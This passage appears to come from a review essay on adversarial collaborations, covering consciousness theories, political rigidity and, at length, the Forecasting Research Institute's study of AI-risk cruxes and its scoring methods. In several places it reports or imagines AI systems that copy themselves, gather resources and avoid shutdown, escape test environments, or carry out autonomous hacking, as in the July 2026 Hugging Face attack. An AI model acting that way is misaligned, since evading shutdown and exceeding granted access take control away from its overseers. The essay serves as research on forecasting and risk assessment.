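Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories, but they declined to name a winner. The theorists' replies show how a side can explain away a failed prediction by blaming an auxiliary assumption, which is one the test relies on but that isn't part of the theory. Tononi's side said the results supported its main claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. It attributed the missing synchrony to having only 12 electrodes in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front, and suggested that its prediction might have named the wrong frequency. The electrode problem is real, as the neutral team acknowledged, but the theorists had approved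 the methods before anyone saw the data. In a February lecture, Dehaene (2026) still argued that cells in the prefrontal cortex encode what a person consciously sees, citing experiments in which nobody had to report it.

Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen part of this. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core that nobody can easily test, so the study tested claims about where in the brain that core operates, which a theorist can revise while keeping the core.

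Critics also thought the predictions were too weak. The psychologist Joel Snyder told Zimmer (2025), who covered the study for the New York Times, that other theories could have generated the same predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, explains how this happens. Every theory has to predict something about every experiment, so some theorists must add assumptions to get a prediction, and then have little confidence in it. Theorists looking for a test that suits everyone can also end up with one that concerns only a side issue.

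The project took seven years from the first meeting to publication. Both camps' theories survived, and members of both have since joined a follow-up test in monkeys and mice, which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### Are conservatives more rigid?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether both are equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are the most rigid. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), supporters of all three views began by listing 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used and striking out every one that any of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how much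 people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

Across two preregistered studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. Half the statements favored the left and half favored the right. In the first study, liberals moved their ratings an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved theirs 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less.

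All the authors accepted these numbers but disagreed about what they meant. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the gap was in the same direction both times, while those who think the two sides are alike can point out that it was tiny. The authors had deliberately not set a cut-off beforehand for how large a gap would matter, because they considered any choice arbitrary and found no suitable benchmark in earlier research. The result would have favoured symmetry with a cut-off of five points and rigidity on the right with a cut-off of one.

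Mayo's *Severity and adversarial collaborations* links the method to severe testing, the idea that scientists should accept a claim only after it survives tests designed to find its flaws. Testing whether conservatives will move less, by any amount, isn't severe, because even if ideology made no difference, random variation would make them move less about half the time.

### Letting AI set out the dispute

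Getting opponents to agree on what they disagree about takes a lot of work, and language models can do some of it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how they helped two opposing groups of researchers design experiments together. People tend to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority, and the groups disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the group shown is also a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities.

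People did overestimate the minority's share, and more so when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses. That is closer to a change of mind than anything in the other three cases, but it doesn't show that AI helped, because Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. A clear result might have brought the camps together without AI.

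They suggest that an AI tool can also make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. That would be harder in a dispute about an AI company's own project, because the critics might not trust a model the company built.

*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further by using AI agents to represent the rival theories. In a simulation with three theories of how people categorize things, the system proposed models and chose informative experiments in a continuous loop. Such a system could design a test quickly, but the people who disagree would still have to say which results would change their verdicts.

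### Better tests, narrower claims and changed minds

An adversarial collaboration can produce a better test without changing anyone's mind. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 projects. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. The arbiters among them had noticed that each team, working alone, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory conclusions. They were all judging their own work, but the cut from 44 measures of rigidity to one is an example of the kind of improvement they meant.

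Adversarial collaborations usually produced a narrower claim, as Hertwig and Kahneman's did. An arbiter of several said both sides had perhaps been exaggerating beforehand.

Changed minds were less common. About 34% of participants reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Nobody said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't updated enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

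Even 34% may be too high for adversarial collaborations in general. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The researchers also relied on people's memories instead of measuring beliefs before and after. Tetlock and Clark advocate the method, and both worked on the rigidity and minority salience studies.

But a study can be useful even if the opponents don't change each other's minds. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the best hope for a successful adversarial collaboration is that other people may change theirs. A foundation deciding whether to fund a safety project is one of those other people. It has no theory to defend, and it can act on the result of a test that experts from both sides helped design, even if those experts still disagree.

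### What a safety project would need

To use an adversarial collaboration to settle whether a project helps or harms, opponents would have to break that question into parts and find one that is both observable and decisive. One part researchers could test is whether a published safety method speeds up work on AI capabilities.

Suppose Maya and Jonas disagree about publishing a new interpretability method because Jonas fears it will help companies build more capable models. They could recruit teams to train a small model to a target score, give the method to a randomly chosen half, and compare how much computing power each group needs. The teams without the method might find a substitute, which would be evidence about how soon others would have made similar progress without it. *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* describes a study that randomly assigned 288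 researchers to work with different amounts of AI help on reproducing social science findings, which shows that random assignment is practical on a fairly large scale in another kind of research.

Maya and Jonas also have less arbitrary cut-offs than the political psychologists did, because theirs are break-even points. Maya would support publication unless the method saved more than 10% of the computing power. Jonas would oppose it unless the saving was below 3%. They will agree if the saving is outside that range and they measure it precisely enough. If the amount of computing power varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, they need about 800 teams in each group to measure the saving to within two percentage points. They couldn't recruit that many human teams, but AI agents now do a good deal of this work and could carry out many of the runs. The agents must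 not have learned the method in training, so the best time for the test is before publication.

The arbiter should also approve each group's data and equipment before the runs begin. Otherwise the losing side can blame poor data, as Habryka's opponents did over Sydney.

Some of Kahneman's rules would need to change. An arbiter can't control the data if a company owns the models and can withhold the results, so the company would have to agree at the start not to withhold them. Joint publication is a problem too, because a paper reporting that a safety method saves 15% of the computing power would advertise the method to everyone Jonas is worried about. The arbiter could publish the size of the saving without describing the method. A seven-year study would be too slow for most decisions about AI, so the sides should agree on a date after which the foundation will decide without them.

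Even a perfect test would settle only part of the question of whether to publish. If the saving is close to zero, and speed was Jonas's only objection, he should support publication. If it is large, he and Maya still have to decide whether what safety researchers learn is worth the faster progress. That depends on how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if advanced AI arrives, say, a month sooner. No experiment can measure this, because history can't be rerun. Trials with small models don't help, because the answer depends on what governments and companies would do with the extra month. On questions like this, opponents can at most write down forecasts and agree which early signs should change them, as the Forecasting Research Institute had people do in its adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

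## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk and how it scored cruxes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

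Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the main arguments for worrying about AI, or that few of the experts could make the case well. So the institute ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. The study mapped beliefs about how dangerous AI is, but not about whether any safety project helps or harms.

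### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to give figures above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

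Every participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts. The two sides argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. All but one of the questions concern events by 2030.

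Kahneman's protocol has opponents agree beforehand what an experiment would show, but no experiment can test forecasts about 2100. Instead, participants estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call these events cruxes. This is a looser use of the word than in double crux, because an event counts if it would change someone's forecast, even if the person would still support and oppose the same projects.

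| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but this is poor evidence that the sceptics were persuasive. Three said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously. (OpenAI had just released GPT-4.) Another had found early humans' record of wiping out related species less bleak than expected.

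The sceptics revised their forecasts in both directions. One doubled a forecast after noticing that most other people's were higher. Another gave more weight to the argument that AIs with many different goals would all seek power, but ended up lowering their forecast because regulation seemed likely to slow the technology.

### Scoring a crux for one person

The institute's first measure, belief VOI, is how far a person can expect an answer to move their forecast. Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. Participants gave P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the probability of U if C happens. The institute then worked out the probability of U if C doesn't happen:

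P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, thinks a certain event is 20% likely, and would lower their forecast to 6.2% if it happened. Their forecast if the event doesn't happen must then be (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) / 0.8 = 29.7%.

To measure the size of each change, the institute uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a change from probability b to probability a, this is:

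KL(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

It comes from a scoring rule that gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to whatever happened. If a is the right probability, KL(a‖b) is how much better they can expect to score by saying a than by saying b. Belief VOI is the average over the two possible answers:

belief VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

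With logarithms to base 10, the fall from 25% to 6.2% has a divergence of 0.0536 and the rise to 29.7% has one of 0.0025. The belief VOI is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. That number is hard to interpret alone, so the institute compares it with the maximum possible score, which comes from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For someone at 25%, the maximum is 0.244, so this crux provides about 5% of it. Half the concerned participants had at least one question that scored about this high for them.

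The equivalent for the sceptics is someone who starts at a probability of 1% and would move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened, or to 0.41% if it didn't. This crux provides about 9.5% of that person's maximum. The maximum is much smaller for them because they are already nearly sure of the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw KL divergence is almost nine times as large for the second change. The first scores higher only as a share of the maximum, at about 5% against 0.8%. The ranking of questions for people with very different starting points therefore depends on whether one uses the raw divergence or the share of the maximum.

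### Scoring a crux for two people

The institute's other measure, VOD, concerns the gap between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, their disagreement is:

D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

This is the same as multiplying the difference between their probabilities by the difference between their log odds. VOD is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement once they know the answer:

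VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so the institute takes the geometric mean of their odds. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, which means the answer should bring the pair closer together, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative, which means the answer should push them further apart.

The best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version, this question had the highest VOD for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues call the sceptic in the median pair Blake and the concerned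 participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If none does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake thought a positive finding was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely, which gives a combined figure of 22.2%. Their expected disagreement is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. The VOD is 0.026, which is 5.35% of their original disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues get their headline figure of 1.2 points by taking 5.35% of 22.7. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

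The best crux did so little partly because people can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. Yael thought a positive finding was 31.5% likely, and Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by that probability, average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation uses a 22.2% probability of a positive finding instead. If Blake had also thought a positive finding was 31.5% likely, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. An answer can be expected to close a gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is.

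A very low forecast also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change it. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1% or higher.

If no evaluator finds the abilities, Yael would become less worried and Blake's forecast would hardly change. If one does, both would become more worried, but Yael's forecast would rise by far more percentage points, widening the gap between them to 30. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a positive finding only 1% likely.

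People on the same side also disagreed about what it would mean if testers found dangerous abilities in AI models. Some concerned participants would take it as a bad sign because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the abilities in time. One sceptic wouldn't be very alarmed because the models might only barely have the abilities.

The strongest divergent crux due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if they said so and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose forecast was close to zero, wouldn't change it in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the gap between their forecasts should grow from 30 points to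 about 33.

### The questions that mattered and the ones that didn't

The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would be.

| By 2030 | Concerned: how likely | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: how likely | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
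| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| An evaluator finds AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
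| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For each side, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people who reason as they do would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers provided 2.4% of the maximum possible information for the concerned side and none for the median sceptic. The question about superforecasters provided 1.15% for the sceptics and 0.43% for the concerned side. Rosenberg and colleagues think people assume that anyone whose reasoning they trust would change their mind only after seeing something important. They doubt that participants would simply be copying others.

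Otherwise the two lists of top questions had nothing in common. The concerned participants cared most about alignment, and their estimate of the risk would drop to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a solution in principle. The sceptics cared about weapons capable of killing everyone, and about AI actually doing harm. For example, they would become much more worried if an AI swung an election without anyone telling it to.

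Six questions had no value for the median participant on either side. They included questions about faster economic growth, compulsory testing, a partisan split over AI, and AI writing review articles and popular apps unaided. More than half of the participants thought 4% growth had little to do with AI risk, and some pointed out the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

Participants also forecast whether world output would jump by more than 15% in a year by 2070. The median concerned participant thought this 43% likely and the median sceptic 2%. This was the most valuable question for the concerned side, at 8.9% of the maximum. Ten of the 22 said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous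 AI was close.

A question with a low belief VOI can still identify a useful warning sign. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% after two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, but thought them so unlikely that the question scored almost zero. High-scoring questions should take priority in research, but a list of events to watch for should also include unlikely ones like these.

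### Why the disagreement lasted

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other. If so, 80 hours of reading and argument should have narrowed the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both views, and the lists mostly matched. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against the explanation moderate in one place and strong in another.

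"Moderate" is fairer, because nobody asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Soares had made the same point in answer to Carlsmith. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to extinction, while some concerned participants multiplied those of the steps needed to avoid it. This difference was a large part of the dispute, and one side may have missed it.

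Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement, since learning the answer to even the best question would close only about 5% of the gap for the typical pair. But participants considered one event at a time, and nobody said what they would think if several happened together, which might well occur.

Different expectations about the longer term explain more of the disagreement. Both sides thought it likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future much sooner, with a median year of 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that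 society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

The institute also asked about a wider set of disasters caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
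| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The two sides nearly agree about the risk over the next 1,000 years, but their agreement may mean little because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over even 100 years. The timing of the danger also affects what to do now, because people who expect it after 2200 can leave more of the work to later generations.

The last explanation is that the two sides reason differently about the future in general. Both thought extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics doubted that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades, while the concerned doubted that humans would go on living safely alongside something much smarter. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted real examples, but the concerned didn't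 think past cases were a good guide to something so new.

This difference may not extend beyond AI. People who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because they have few precedents to cite. Researchers would have to ask the same people about subjects unrelated to AI to find out whether the concerned participants trust theoretical arguments more in general.

### Weaknesses of the study

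One reader, whose estimates were otherwise close to the concerned group's, objected to the emphasis on extinction because they thought an extremely bad outcome from AI was perhaps five times as likely. The question about when AI takes over from humans was also unclear, because it might cover a future in which people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully serve their interests, or one in which people gradually turn themselves into AIs.

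Rosenberg and colleagues agree that some of their definitions may not match people's ideas of which futures are bad. They also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The two sides' medians were 32% and 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. But that question doesn't cover extremely bad outcomes in which most people survive.

The METR question was similarly ambiguous. One person could count an AI as avoiding shutdown if it rented servers from several companies and restarted whenever one copy stopped, while another could require that it be able to break into secure data centres and run there undetected. People who interpret the question differently will seem to disagree about what the evidence means.

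The sample is far from random. The institute chose people because they disagreed and because it expected them to discuss things well, so their medians show little about what AI researchers or forecasters in general think. Rosenberg and colleagues also kept the group small so that everyone could engage deeply. To test how much their rankings depended on who took part, they repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants. The ranking of the concerned group's top questions was fairly stable. Among the sceptics, the superforecasters' question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws, but the order of most of the rest was noise.

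The most serious weakness of belief VOI and VOD is that they are calculated entirely from people's answers about how an event would change their forecasts, and people may not know how they would react. The concerned group generally said that new AI policies would barely move them, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers had started paying attention. Their median forecast if two growing disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question but 17% when they spent an hour, so an event that had looked like a warning became mildly reassuring.

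### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another way the institute looked for good questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. They could then suppose that one of those events had happened and name a later event that would change their forecast again. This produces a branching diagram with a forecast at the end of each path.

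The tree partly solves the problem of considering one event at a time, because a later question can depend on how an earlier one turned out. Unlike the argument maps discussed earlier, it shows observable events rather than the reasons behind people's forecasts.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters rated. They compared 13 of these with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 had a higher belief VOI than any of the ten. The questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Those due between 2050 and 2070 were 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

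The best question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. It scored an average of 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites. Another strong question was whether AI systems in some country would shut many people out of normal life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

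The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, whose users mostly choose questions because the events interest them rather than to learn about extinction risk. But it does show that an AI question's popularity is a poor indicator of how informative it is about extinction. The interview questions were more often about alignment (20%, against 12% on the sites) and harm caused by AI (20% against 7%).

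The experts and the superforecasters differed in much the same way as the two sides in the adversarial collaboration. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. But the experts were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were mostly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of expertise and worry. They also found the process laborious and suggested limiting each interview to one or two questions, perhaps with help from language models.

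### The forecasts at the end of 2026

AI has advanced faster than most people in the 2022 tournament expected. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

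The experts did better on these questions, though they were also too cautious. But counting only the advances that happened favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, so a fair comparison would also include advances that people expected but that didn't happen. Even if the experts clearly did better, that wouldn't show that they are right about extinction, because someone can predict a model's abilities well and still be wrong about what it would do with them.

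Some kinds of AI progress would also have given the participants little information about the danger. In one question, the adversarial collaboration's participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, with medians of 20% and 10%, but the answer had no informational value for the median sceptic. For the concerned group, it had only 0.3% of the maximum value, and the median forecast of the danger was slightly lower if AI succeeded (20%) than if it didn't (24%).

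The event in another question may already have happened, depending on how one reads it. The question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, and autonomous hacking was on the list of behaviours that counted. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to meet that condition. OpenAI responded by pausing training and holding back some work, which isn't clearly an attempt to disable the system. If it counts, the original medians imply that the sceptics should move to 0.2% and the concerned to 30%, which would widen the gap between them in percentage points.

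The agents' escapes in 2026 are also relevant to the METR question, but they don't settle it. An evaluator would have to conclude that models can do all three things, and escaping a test environment shows only some of what is needed.

Fast progress need not have brought the two sides together either. It weakens the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for such dangerous AI. One sceptic said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later, so he has reason to reconsider if the technology arrives early. Fast progress does much less to weaken their arguments that killing everyone is hard and that an AI would have no particular reason to try. In the institute's later work, superforecasters and experts have tended to agree more closely about biological and cyber risks from AI, which are nearer and more specific than extinction by 2100. If someone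 surveys the superforecasters again in 2030, the question about their own views will show directly whether they have moved.

### From forecasts of risk to verdicts on projects

A few of the events in the study were things that people might campaign for, such as an enforced international pause of at least six months in AI development. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if this happened and about 22% if it didn't. This difference may not reflect strong support for a pause, because participants mostly seem to have imagined everything else that would probably be true in a world that had agreed to one. Such a world might be safer because its governments cooperate well, even if the pause itself did nothing.

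The same problem affects the question about compulsory testing, which made no difference to the median participant's forecast on either side. Testing might reduce the risk, but a government's decision to require it might suggest that AI had become more frightening. A participant who thought these effects cancelled out would give the same forecast either way and could still strongly support the law. Rosenberg and colleagues say they can't conclude much about whether participants thought an event would itself be good or bad. To find out whether participants thought a project would help or harm, they would have had to ask for two forecasts that differed only in whether the project went ahead.

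A large gap in risk forecasts may also make no difference to what people should do. One sceptic argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". By the institute's measures, someone who forecasts 1% and someone who forecasts 25% disagree enormously.

Whether the sceptic is right depends on the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, but that its side effects would be as bad as adding 0.05 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 25% expects the project to remove 2.5 points, and someone who puts it at 1% expects it to remove 0.1, so both should support it. The median sceptic, at 0.12%, expects it to remove only 0.012 points and should oppose it. The project breaks even at a risk of 0.5%, so a fall from 1% to 0.12% changes whether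 someone should support it. A fall from 25% to 1% does not, even though it is almost 40 times as large by the institute's measure.

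## Whether argument changes minds and decisions about AI safety

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their forecasts, but they had already thought hard about the subject. A lecture at Harvard University in March 2026 gives some evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade.

### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave to an anonymous survey before and after the event. Nate Soares first spoke for about 13 minutes on why he expects sufficiently advanced AI to threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another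 13 minutes.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. With each range counted at its midpoint, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median is misleadingly large because the median could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times.

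| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

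People who already knew the subject well changed their views least. Someone who has heard an argument before has little reason to update on hearing it again, so this doesn't mean they were closed-minded. Two of the ten experts became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the claim that models trained on human writing are better placed to understand human values. But if those two people were equally likely to become more or less worried, both would have become less worried a quarter of the time by chance.

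The event also created a disagreement, with people who knew more giving lower estimates afterwards. Beforehand, estimates had no clear relation to how much people knew. Newcomers' confidence in their answers rose too, by 0.8 on a five-point scale for those who had known a little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could also be the effect of an hour with a persuasive speaker.

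The study had no control group and no follow-up, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The audience was also unusual, starting with a median of 50%, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 didn't take the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would still be more than four points, but it would be smaller if some left because the talk had made them less worried.

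The survey measured beliefs about risk but included no questions about what respondents would do. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but someone who agrees can still support or oppose almost any particular project.

### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

Field's survey of 111 AI experts seems to point the other way, because the least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety. Field asked how well respondents knew four AI safety concepts, including scalable oversight and instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

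Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But some of the links between familiarity and opinion were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

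Field also describes two clusters of beliefs. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who lean towards the first view want AGI sooner. Field grouped beliefs rather than people, linking two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so many experts could hold some beliefs from each cluster.

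If beliefs come in bundles like this, someone who gives up one might revise the others too. Or the whole bundle might come from a general attitude to technology, in which case no single belief in it is a crux.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. A survey can't show this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so familiarity and worry would be correlated even if learning the concepts changed no one's views. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also attended, and they were probably worried before they applied. The correlation also depends on who answers. At Harvard, where everyone had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, familiarity had no clear relation to worry before the event.

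To find out whether learning changes views, someone has to teach a randomly chosen group. Field did a small version of this by giving each expert one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The experts rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

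This experiment is the better evidence about persuasion because Field assigned the readings at random. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes and didn't teach the concepts Field had asked about, so a course on instrumental convergence might have a larger effect.

### Votes on a sliding scale

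The EA Forum has run debate weeks in which readers mark their position on a scale and can move it as they read. One in July 2024 was about AI welfare, the question of whether and how the interests of AI systems matter. Tremlett (2024) reports in *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* that 558 people voted. Of these, 53, or about one in ten, moved their vote by at least a quarter of the scale, twice as many as the organisers had aimed for.

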